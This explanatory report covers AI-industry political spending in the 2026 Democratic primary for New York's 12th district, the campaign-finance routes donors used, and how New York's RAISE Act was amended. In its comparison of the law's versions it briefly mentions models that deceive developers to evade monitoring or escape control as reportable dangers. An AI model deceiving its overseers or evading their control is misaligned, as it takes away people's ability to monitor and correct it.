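# AI Industry Spending in the 2026 Democratic Primary for New York's 12th District

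## The district, the candidates and the rules on outside money

On 23 June 2026 Micah Lasher, a member of the New York State Assembly, won the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12), in midtown and upper Manhattan. Alex Bores, also an assemblyman, finished second, four points behind. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety duties for developers of the most capable AI models, and he wanted Congress to regulate AI too. Political groups, most with money from rival parts of the AI industry, spent a total of $27 million for and against him, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future, the network that opposed Bores, was funded largely by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the family of OpenAI's president. The largest spender on his side was Jobs and Democracy PAC, a group aligned with Public First Action, a nonprofit that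 had received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic says that gift could not be spent on federal election activity.

### A seat that the primary decides

NY-12 stretches roughly from 14th Street to 110th Street (West Side Spirit, *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*, 2026). It has about 770,000 residents and is the smallest congressional district in the country by area. *What the 15 Wealthiest Congressional Districts Have in Common* (Jeffrey, 2025) ranks it fifth by Census Bureau income figures for 2024, with a median household income of $153,117, compared with $81,604 nationally.

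Republicans do not win in New York's 12th District. In 2024 Kamala Harris took 80.8% of the district's vote to Donald Trump's 17.2%, according to Inside Elections' *New York 12th District*, and Jerrold Nadler, the Democrat who held the seat, did almost exactly as well as Harris. Registered Democrats outnumber registered Republicans by more than six to one, and Lasher's Republican opponent, a lawyer named Caroline Shinkle, had about $74,000 on hand, according to Campbell and Wuthmann's *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (2026). Lasher won in November, a result the Washington Examiner had called "all but certain" on primary night in *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

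The Democratic primary in effect chose the district's member of Congress, perhaps for a long time. Nadler had sat in the House since 1992. When he announced his retirement in September 2025, he said it was time for a younger politician to represent the district. Ambitious Manhattan Democrats might not get another such opening for decades, and many ran. Several dropped out before the vote as the race grew more expensive.

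New York's primaries are closed, so only registered Democrats could vote in NY-12's Democratic primary, the decisive contest for the seat. Just under 108,000 people voted, about a third of the number who voted in the district's House race in November 2024.

The primary has no runoff and does not use the ranked ballot that New York City uses in its mayoral primaries. The candidate with the most votes wins, however small the share, and Lasher won with 39%. With eight names on the ballot, a group can keep one candidate out of Congress without persuading voters to back a particular rival, if its attack ads turn away enough of that candidate's supporters for somebody else to finish ahead.

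### Eight Democrats

By April, four of the eight candidates led in polling, fundraising and local press coverage, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*. They agreed on most things, and Bores could not name a single policy disagreement with Lasher in an interview with the New Yorker. Voters had to choose largely on biography, style and each candidate's backers.

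Lasher, 44, had been in the Assembly only since 2025, but he had spent much of his career in New York government, with jobs under Nadler, Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul, all of whom endorsed him. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) recounts that he pitched himself as the most experienced candidate. He could also count on support from the Upper West Side, Nadler's home base. No AI group set out to elect him, but Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC that supported him.

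Bores, 35, has represented the Upper East Side in the Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked in software before entering politics, including at the data-analysis company Palantir. He described himself as the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win elected office in New York State, and he made AI regulation a large part of his campaign. Carolyn Maloney, a former member of Congress from the Upper East Side, endorsed him, and so did the city's main teachers' union.

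Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, had worked at the State Department but was better known as a writer and social media personality. He argued that his online following showed he could reach young voters whom conventional Democrats were losing. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, endorsed him. He led several polls in February and March but fell behind Bores in the May polls.

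George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, co-founded the Lincoln Project, a group that campaigns against Trump. He promised to serve a single term and to spend it on impeaching Trump and his cabinet. His campaign had raised $6.6 million by 3 June, more than any other in the race.

The other candidates on the ballot were Nina Schwalbe, a scientist; Laura Dunn, an attorney; Patrick Timmins, who had run for Manhattan district attorney the year before; and Christopher Diep, a tutor and software engineer.

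### Where a million dollars can go

In his victory speech Lasher addressed "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat. The phrase is imprecise, because federal law treats a company, its executives, its investors and its employees as separate donors. They face different restrictions, and only some of the ways they can spend money on a race put the donor's name on the public record. To see the differences, suppose that an investor in an AI company has $1 million and wants to change the result in NY-12.

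An investor with $1 million to spend on the primary can give very little of it directly to a candidate. In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election. The primary and the general election count separately (Inside Political Law, 2025), so the investor can give $7,000 in all, but only $3,500 of that can go towards winning the primary. Giving the candidate the full million for the primary would take 285 other donors, each contributing the maximum from their own money, because federal law forbids giving in someone else's name. The investor's company cannot give the candidate anything. It may sponsor a political action committee (PAC) that collects voluntary contributions from its staff, but even an established PAC can give a candidate only $5,000 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a chart from the Federal Election Commission (FEC),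 the agency that collects and publishes campaign finance reports.

In addition to following these low caps, campaigns must publicly report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200. This makes it easy to find an employee of an AI company who gave Bores or Lasher $3,500.

The caps also help explain why outside money played such a large role. The eight campaigns together had raised about $17.7 million by 3 June, while outside groups spent more than $39 million on the race, according to Campbell and Wuthmann's reading of FEC records.

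#### Buying the ads directly

Instead of giving to the candidate, our investor could spend the whole million on advertising. This is legally called an independent expenditure, and there is no limit on its size. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines it as spending on an ad that expressly urges voters to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate and that the buyer did not make in cooperation with a candidate or party. An ad that says "Smith for Congress" expressly urges a vote. So does an ad without such words if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to vote for or against someone.

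Every such ad must carry a notice that names whoever paid for it and states that no candidate authorised it. On television, the written notice must stay on screen for at least four seconds and fill at least 4% of the picture's height. The investor must also report the spending within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000 (FEC, *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*), and within 24 hours once it reaches $1,000 in the last 20 days before the vote (FEC, *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*). In this version, the public sees who paid, how much, and which candidate the money supported or opposed, usually before election day.

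#### Giving to a super PAC

Most big donors prefer to pay an organisation to spend on elections for them. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces the form to two court cases. In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions could spend without limit on elections. A federal appeals court then ruled in *SpeechNow v. FEC* that the government cannot cap gifts to a group that only spends independently. It reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt candidates, gifts that fund it do not either.

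The investor can therefore write one cheque for $1 million, and the company can write another. The super PAC must report both donors to the FEC, but a voter watching its ads sees only the group's name. An ad against Bores had to name Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate that paid for it, but did not have to mention Andreessen Horowitz. An ad for him from Jobs and Democracy PAC had to name that committee but not its donors.

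A second gap comes from the reporting schedule. Super PACs report large ad purchases within a day or two but report their donors later, and the last donor reports due before this primary covered gifts made no later than 3 June. If the investor gave on 5 June, New Yorkers could have seen the ads that week and looked up their cost almost at once, but they would not have learned the investor's name until July, after the vote.

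Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not pay for independent expenditures, directly or through a super PAC. The contractor ban applies to a company that holds a federal contract, but not to the personal money of its executives, investors or employees. "OpenAI money" or "Anthropic money" could mean the company's own funds or money from any of these individuals, and the law treats them differently.

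#### Giving to a nonprofit

The last route, the 501(c)(4), has the least clear rules. Named after a section of the tax code, it is a nonprofit that exists to promote "social welfare". It may lobby without limit, and the IRS allows it to do some campaign work as long as that is not its primary activity. There is no firm line at which campaign work becomes primary. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* lists how to measure primary activity among the open questions. Many lawyers treat half of a group's spending as the ceiling for campaign work.

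A 501(c)(4) usually does not have to name its donors to the public. What becomes visible of the investor's $1 million depends on what the nonprofit does with it:

- If it pays for lobbying, research or general advertising about AI policy, the investor's name need never appear.
- If it buys ads for or against a candidate, it must report the spending. It must also name donors who gave more than $200 for the purpose of influencing federal elections, a duty that follows from the court decision behind the FEC's *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees*. A donor who gave for the group's general purposes can stay anonymous.
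- If it passes the money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor. The trail generally ends there, at an organisation whose name may reveal very little.

The ban on giving in another's name also applies here, so the investor may not use the nonprofit merely to pass money along. Proving a violation would require evidence of what the donor and the nonprofit agreed to, which outsiders rarely have.

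Donors can choose to disclose their gifts, and the public knows of Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action because the company announced it. A donor can also restrict a gift to work outside elections, as Anthropic says it did. The restriction applies only to that gift, so a nonprofit that uses the gift to pay for lobbying can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

### Keeping a distance from the candidate

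Outside spending is unlimited only if it is independent of the candidate. The FEC considers an ad coordinated if it meets all three parts of a test. First, someone other than the campaign paid for it. Second, it is a covered kind of ad, such as one that names a House candidate and runs in the district within 90 days of the election. Third, some contact shaped the ad. For example, the candidate asked for it or helped decide when it would run, or a campaign worker took inside plans to the group within the previous 120 days. A coordinated ad counts as a contribution to the candidate. If the investor's $1 million ad were coordinated, it would exceed the limit for the primary by $996,500.

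The limits on coordination between campaigns and super PACs leave a lot of room. A super PAC can generally build its ads from material on a candidate's public website, so campaigns post the photographs, footage and talking points they want used. One consulting firm can work for both the campaign and the super PAC if a written firewall policy separates the two teams. A candidate may also answer a group's questions about policy, as long as they don't discuss the campaign's plans or needs. This last exception may be the most useful in a race like this one, because an AI group could ask a candidate about his position on regulation and then legally spend millions based on the answer.

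On 30 June, a week after the primary, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The ruling did not change the caps on contributions to candidates or the coordination rules for super PACs, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties*.

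Enforcement was a bigger problem, because the FEC needs four commissioners to issue a fine or open an audit and had lacked them since 1 May 2025. Early in the primary season, NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026) reported that only two commissioners were in office and 195 enforcement matters were waiting. Staff kept publishing the filings, which is why the spending in NY-12 is on record. The law also stayed in force, as Garrett (2025) pointed out in a report for Congress, and the Justice Department could still prosecute crimes. But anyone who complained to the FEC about coordination or a hidden donor in this race had no prospect of a ruling before the vote. Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026) reported that a Senate committee did not advance two nominees for the empty seats until 1 December 2026, four weeks after the general election.

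## The New York AI safety law that made Bores a target

Leading the Future's campaign against Bores grew out of a New York state bill he wrote. The leading AI companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Bores came to think they were violating the spirit of those commitments. He said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that they were skipping safety checks and releasing models without any public account of their safety. He wanted the state to set a binding minimum safety standard for every large developer, because a company that has to raise money or meet a profit target has a strong incentive to cut corners.

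Bores showed the companies an early draft in 2024 and another that December, and some sent detailed comments. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in March 2025, and both houses passed it on 12 June. Gounardes compared AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025).

### Six months of lobbying

The law's requirements could still change after the vote. A New York governor can sign a bill, veto it, or agree to sign only if legislators promise to amend it, so the lobbyists focused on Governor Kathy Hochul from June to December 2025.

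Most of the organised opposition came from the technology industry. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill, and Chamber of Progress told her that it lacked "a concrete benefit to public welfare". Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, also urged a veto, according to the National Law Review. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent money on lobbying in their own names as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were behind another push for a veto, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Universities joined the opposition through a coalition called the AI Alliance, according to the Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.

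The American Innovators Network was especially active. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) describes it as a coalition of young AI companies and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. In a memo to legislators, the network supported rules for "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but complained that the RAISE Act and similar bills went far beyond that. Transformer found in state disclosure records that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. The network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads, some of which gave voters a form letter to send to the governor.

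San Francisco Public Press credits Leading the Future with a campaign to "champion responsible AI" in New York, but the phrase comes from a lobbying firm's contract with the American Innovators Network. Leading the Future and the network are separate organisations, though Andreessen Horowitz backed both.

Labour groups, some start-ups and investors, and prominent researchers supported the bill, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. More than 150 parents wrote to Hochul on 12 December asking her to sign it without changes, according to a press roundup by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill. Transformer also cites polling in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. Few voters follow state technology bills, though, and support in such polls depends heavily on how the pollster describes the bill.

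### What Hochul changed

In December Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced their text with an almost word-for-word copy of SB 53, the AI safety law that California had adopted in September, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators negotiated some of their provisions back in, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In a memo that day, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

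The text Hochul signed in December was still the June version. The agreed changes came in a second bill, which repealed and replaced that text. The legislature finished passing the second bill on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

The American Prospect described the changes as a major victory for the AI interests that had lobbied for them. Lobbying probably does not fully explain the changes, since Hochul had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI, as Bloomberg Tax noted that August, and California had just passed a law she could copy.

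The table compares the bill passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the amended law, whose text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Both use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability, and both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
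| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a model above the line and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models | Any developer that trains a model above the line, but most duties apply only to "large" developers, with revenue above $500 million a year |
| What they must publish | A safety and security protocol, with redactions | A short report on each new model; large developers add a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
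| Releasing an unsafe model | Illegal if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban |
| What counts as catastrophic | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
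| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The third row shows the biggest loss for the bill's supporters. Under the June text, a developer could not release a model or use it in its own business if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer from doing so. It was unclear how strict this would be in practice. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

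The amended law instead requires a large developer to write and follow its own framework, which explains how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to lower the risk. The attorney general can seek a fine if the company breaks its framework or makes misleading statements about it. But the company may rewrite the framework, even to loosen it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

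The amended law also narrows what developers have to report. Under the June text, they had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it) if the theft gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law requires them to report theft only if it results in death or injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

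Some of the changes made the law stricter. The casualty threshold fell by about half, and the list of catastrophic dangers now includes a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another schedule agreed with the state. The ordinary deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours in both versions, although the Verge article says that Hochul gave companies more time.

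### One developer under both versions

A hypothetical New York start-up has annual revenue of $40 million and has spent $200 million on computing to train a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before release, its testers find that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company releases it anyway, and a month later an intruder copies the model's weights.

Under the June text, this start-up is a large developer because large developers are defined by their spending. Before releasing the model, it must write a safety protocol, publish it, send copies to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It must also add safeguards, and it may not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains. If it releases the model anyway, it risks a court order and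 a fine of up to $10 million. It must report the theft within 72 hours, because the theft of a model that can help someone make a virus is evidence of increased risk.

Under the amended law, the same start-up falls well short of the $500 million revenue threshold. When it releases the model, it must publish a report with basic facts like the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. It doesn't need a safety framework or have to publish what its testers found, and the law doesn't stop it from releasing the model. It has to report the theft only if somebody dies or is hurt. If it breaks the rules that do apply to it, the attorney general can't use the law's clause on fines, which covers only large developers.

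Now suppose the model sells well and revenue reaches $600 million. Starting the next calendar year, the company must publish a framework and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also register with the state, name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The company may release a model that can help make a virus if its framework allows it. If the framework rules it out, the company could be fined up to $1 million for the release, about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

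A developer could plausibly spend heavily while earning little revenue. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be doing large training runs without selling anything.

### How it compares with California's SB 53

The amended RAISE Act and SB 53 share the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same basic duties to publish a framework, report on new models and report incidents. Hochul presented the match as an advantage, saying in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that it creates "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Tech:NYC, which had wanted a veto, thanked her in a statement after she signed.

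New York's law is still stricter in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days in California. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, while a California framework must describe the company's approach. New York's fines reach $3 million for repeat violations, while California's maximum is $1 million. However, California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies. The final RAISE Act has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

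The most important difference could be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to carry out the law and require further reports from developers without new legislation. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026 and said the state might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI models, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Bores's original bill did not require a kill switch. The office's express power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, so requiring a kill switch would probably take a new law.

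By November the office had opened registration for large developers, who have until 1 January 2027 to sign up. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### The dispute over federal preemption

Many of the bill's opponents objected to any state regulating AI developers. They wanted federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

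The opponents point out that a developer usually releases a model across the whole country at once. Suppose New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, California allows 15 days, and a third state bans models that the other two permit. The developer has to track all three sets of rules and will often find it simplest to follow the strictest one everywhere, which lets one state legislature set policy for the other 49. The opponents say this slows development and hurts small companies most, because they have fewer lawyers. The White House made a similar argument in March 2026, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

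Leading the Future made the same complaint about the RAISE Act. Its affiliate Think Big released its first ad against Bores before Hochul signed the bill. The American Prospect quotes the ad as saying that the bill "hands AI to state regulators". Hochul's rewrite did not resolve that complaint, because the amended law still puts a state office in charge. Leading the Future continued its campaign against Bores after the law became much weaker.

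OpenAI expressed support for the law when Hochul signed it, unlike the network that its president's family helped to fund. Anthropic also expressed support. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, so if Bores lost to him, the seat would still go to a supporter of the law.

The law's sponsors agree that a federal standard would be better. But Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". Bores said the best version of the law would be federal, but that "the optimal version is one that exists". They worry that if Congress cancelled the state laws before it agreed on its own rules, a developer could drop its safety framework without breaking any law.

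So far there is little evidence that laws like New York's slow developers down. The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, and according to its preamble, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, found that the toughest state bills had failed and that those that became law mostly match what the industry was already doing. The New York law also allows the state's office to let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

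The opponents have a stronger argument when they warn about future state laws, because the next state doesn't have to copy California as Hochul did. By June 2026, three state laws already covered frontier developers. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more, six months after the president had warned them not to.

### Where preemption stood in December 2026

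Republicans in Congress tried in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but then left the measure out of the annual defence bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot overturn a state law by itself, so the administration still needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

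Two drafts in 2026 offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gave as examples a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. It said the draft would keep transparency reporting for frontier developers while exempting start-ups. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the wording could also override all three state laws on frontier developers.

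A Senate draft followed in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it too would override state AI laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The provision on blocking models is closer to the bill Bores passed in June 2025 than to the law Hochul left in place.

Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to remain after the change of control, although the new Congress could pass a federal standard, which Trump could veto. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

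## Leading the Future's campaign against Bores

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with the RAISE Act. Its backers wanted Congress to adopt light, uniform rules for AI and planned to support candidates from both parties. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported the launch that month in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*.

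Two political consultants run the network. Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, was once press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt, a Republican, founded the digital campaign firm Targeted Victory and worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign.

The parent super PAC collects most of the money but had not bought any election ads itself by late April 2026, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit watchdog Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC that May. It had instead sent $10 million each to American Mission, a super PAC that backs Republicans, and Think Big, one that backs Democrats. In almost identical mission statements on their websites, each promises to support "pro-AI" candidates from its party and oppose those who are not. The same donors can therefore pay for ads aimed at Republicans in Texas and at Democrats in Manhattan.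 Think Big ran the ads against Bores because the NY-12 contest was a Democratic primary.

The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) led by Nathan Leamer that tries to shift public opinion on AI policy. Build American AI and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption in 2025, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

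### Who paid

Most of the money came from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna. The table shows the main gifts in FEC records as of the end of April 2026.

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Type of gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $50 million | Leading the Future | Investment firm and its owners |
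| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future | AI company executive |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future | Executive's spouse |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | Leading the Future | AI company |
| Ron Conway | $500,000 | Think Big | Investor |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, apparently controlled by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | $250,000 | American Mission | Investor's company |

Campaign Legal Center lists $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, with $50 million from the firm and $25 million from each founder. This total probably counts the same $50 million twice, because FEC reports can show a gift under a firm's name and again under its partners' names. The Tech Oversight Project put Leading the Future's total at $75 million and attributed a third of it to the Brockmans, which leaves at most $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders combined.

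Other published totals are higher. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported in February that the group had raised more than $125 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the network's filings for 2025 showed only $50.8 million. The higher figure probably included pledges.

### The connection to OpenAI

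No public record shows a gift to the network from OpenAI itself. Three weeks before the primary, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate and had no employee-funded PAC. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and said that it did not direct the group's activities "or have visibility into their operations".

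Brockman told Wired in February that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, according to Obsolete, a publication critical of the company. Gizmodo noted that the Brockmans had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc, a super PAC that supports Trump. That gave Bores an easy line of attack in a heavily Democratic district.

OpenAI's statement did not mention the part played by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. The Wall Street Journal reported that he, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in early conversations about the need to shape policy in the industry's favour. Wired reported that Lehane "helped set up" Leading the Future. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that the group's organisers consulted him at the start, but said he had no current involvement. People in AI policy circles believe that Lehane chose Vlasto to co-lead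 the group. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked, which suggests it may be true but doesn't prove it.

The strongest evidence for a closer tie comes from a network insider, Leamer, who told Transformer by text message in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto rather than with him. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

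Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, who gave money to the super PAC that funds Leamer's group, Build American AI. Outsiders can't check this because the group doesn't have to name its donors. Public First Action, on the other side of the race, doesn't have to either.

Some OpenAI employees were unhappy about the connection. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to clarify it, an employee told Transformer. After the company published its statement, the alignment researcher Jason Wolfe welcomed it and said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was pleased that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington quoted by Obsolete, said that congressional offices routinely described Leading the Future's positions as what "OpenAI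 wants".

Lehane had also distanced OpenAI from the group's methods, saying the company was not "so much into the tactics". In May, Wired reported that an agency working for Build American AI was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had run several fake accounts on X, including one that posed as a militant opponent of AI and posted violent memes.

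OpenAI and the Leading the Future network did not always agree on policy. OpenAI supported the RAISE Act in the same month that Think Big was running ads against the bill's author. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill, SB 315, and Build American AI endorsed it soon afterwards. The network may have been following OpenAI, but the bill had already passed the legislature, so the network gave up little by endorsing it. The American Innovators Network, the coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz that had lobbied against the RAISE Act, opposed the Illinois bill too. Leading the Future therefore had to satisfy major donors whose companies increasingly wanted different laws.

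### What crypto companies did to Katie Porter

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily on the 2024 elections. Lehane helped set up Fairshake before he joined OpenAI, according to Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*. Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which advocates for AI regulation, says the two networks also have much the same structure.

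One of Fairshake's best-known targets was Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who ran for the Senate in 2024. According to a New Yorker profile of Lehane, republished by Coinlive, Porter was doing well in the polls when Fairshake began attacking her on television. The ads called her a "bully" and a "con" and falsely implied that she had recently taken campaign money from big drug and oil companies. They did not mention cryptocurrency. Porter finished third in the primary with 15% of the vote.

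The New Yorker concluded that the ads clearly hurt Porter. It is harder to know whether they decided the result, because she was also running against Adam Schiff, a well-known Democrat with much more money. People familiar with Fairshake told the magazine that its supporters didn't care much about Porter and wanted other politicians to notice. One person described the message as a threat to end the career of anyone "even slightly critical of us".

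The cryptocurrency industry spent more than $130 million on the 2024 general elections through super PACs, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. It helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, and supported the Democratic Senate candidates Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who both won and later voted for a major crypto law. This doesn't show that fear of Fairshake, one of the industry's super PACs, changed anyone's vote, since the group chose to support candidates who were already friendly or open to persuasion. But Congress did become more helpful to the industry, and AI investors could reasonably see Fairshake as a success worth copying.

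Few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency in 2024, and politicians could accommodate the industry without losing much support. But many voters were already worried about AI when Leading the Future started. In a Gallup poll cited by NOTUS, 80% of Americans favoured AI safety even if it slowed the technology down.

### The first target

Bores entered the race in October 2025. In an article for the Nation, Bores (2026) recalls learning in a call on 16 November that Leading the Future had made him its main target and would spend "millions" against him.

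Moffatt and Vlasto announced the campaign the next morning. They accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to a CNBC report republished as Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Three weeks later, Bores writes, the group raised its commitment to at least $10 million. That was about 50% more than the best-funded candidate in the primary had raised by the following June.

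Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, and anyone negotiating over the bill could now see that its author faced an expensive campaign against him. Moffatt and Vlasto may or may not have chosen the date because the bill was still unsigned.

Think Big paid $118,350 on 10 December to make and place its first digital ad, in which it claimed that the RAISE Act would hand AI to state regulators. Vlasto made the same argument, saying that Bores wanted to give control of AI to "Albany bureaucrats" to please "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". "Doomer" is a dismissive term for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe.

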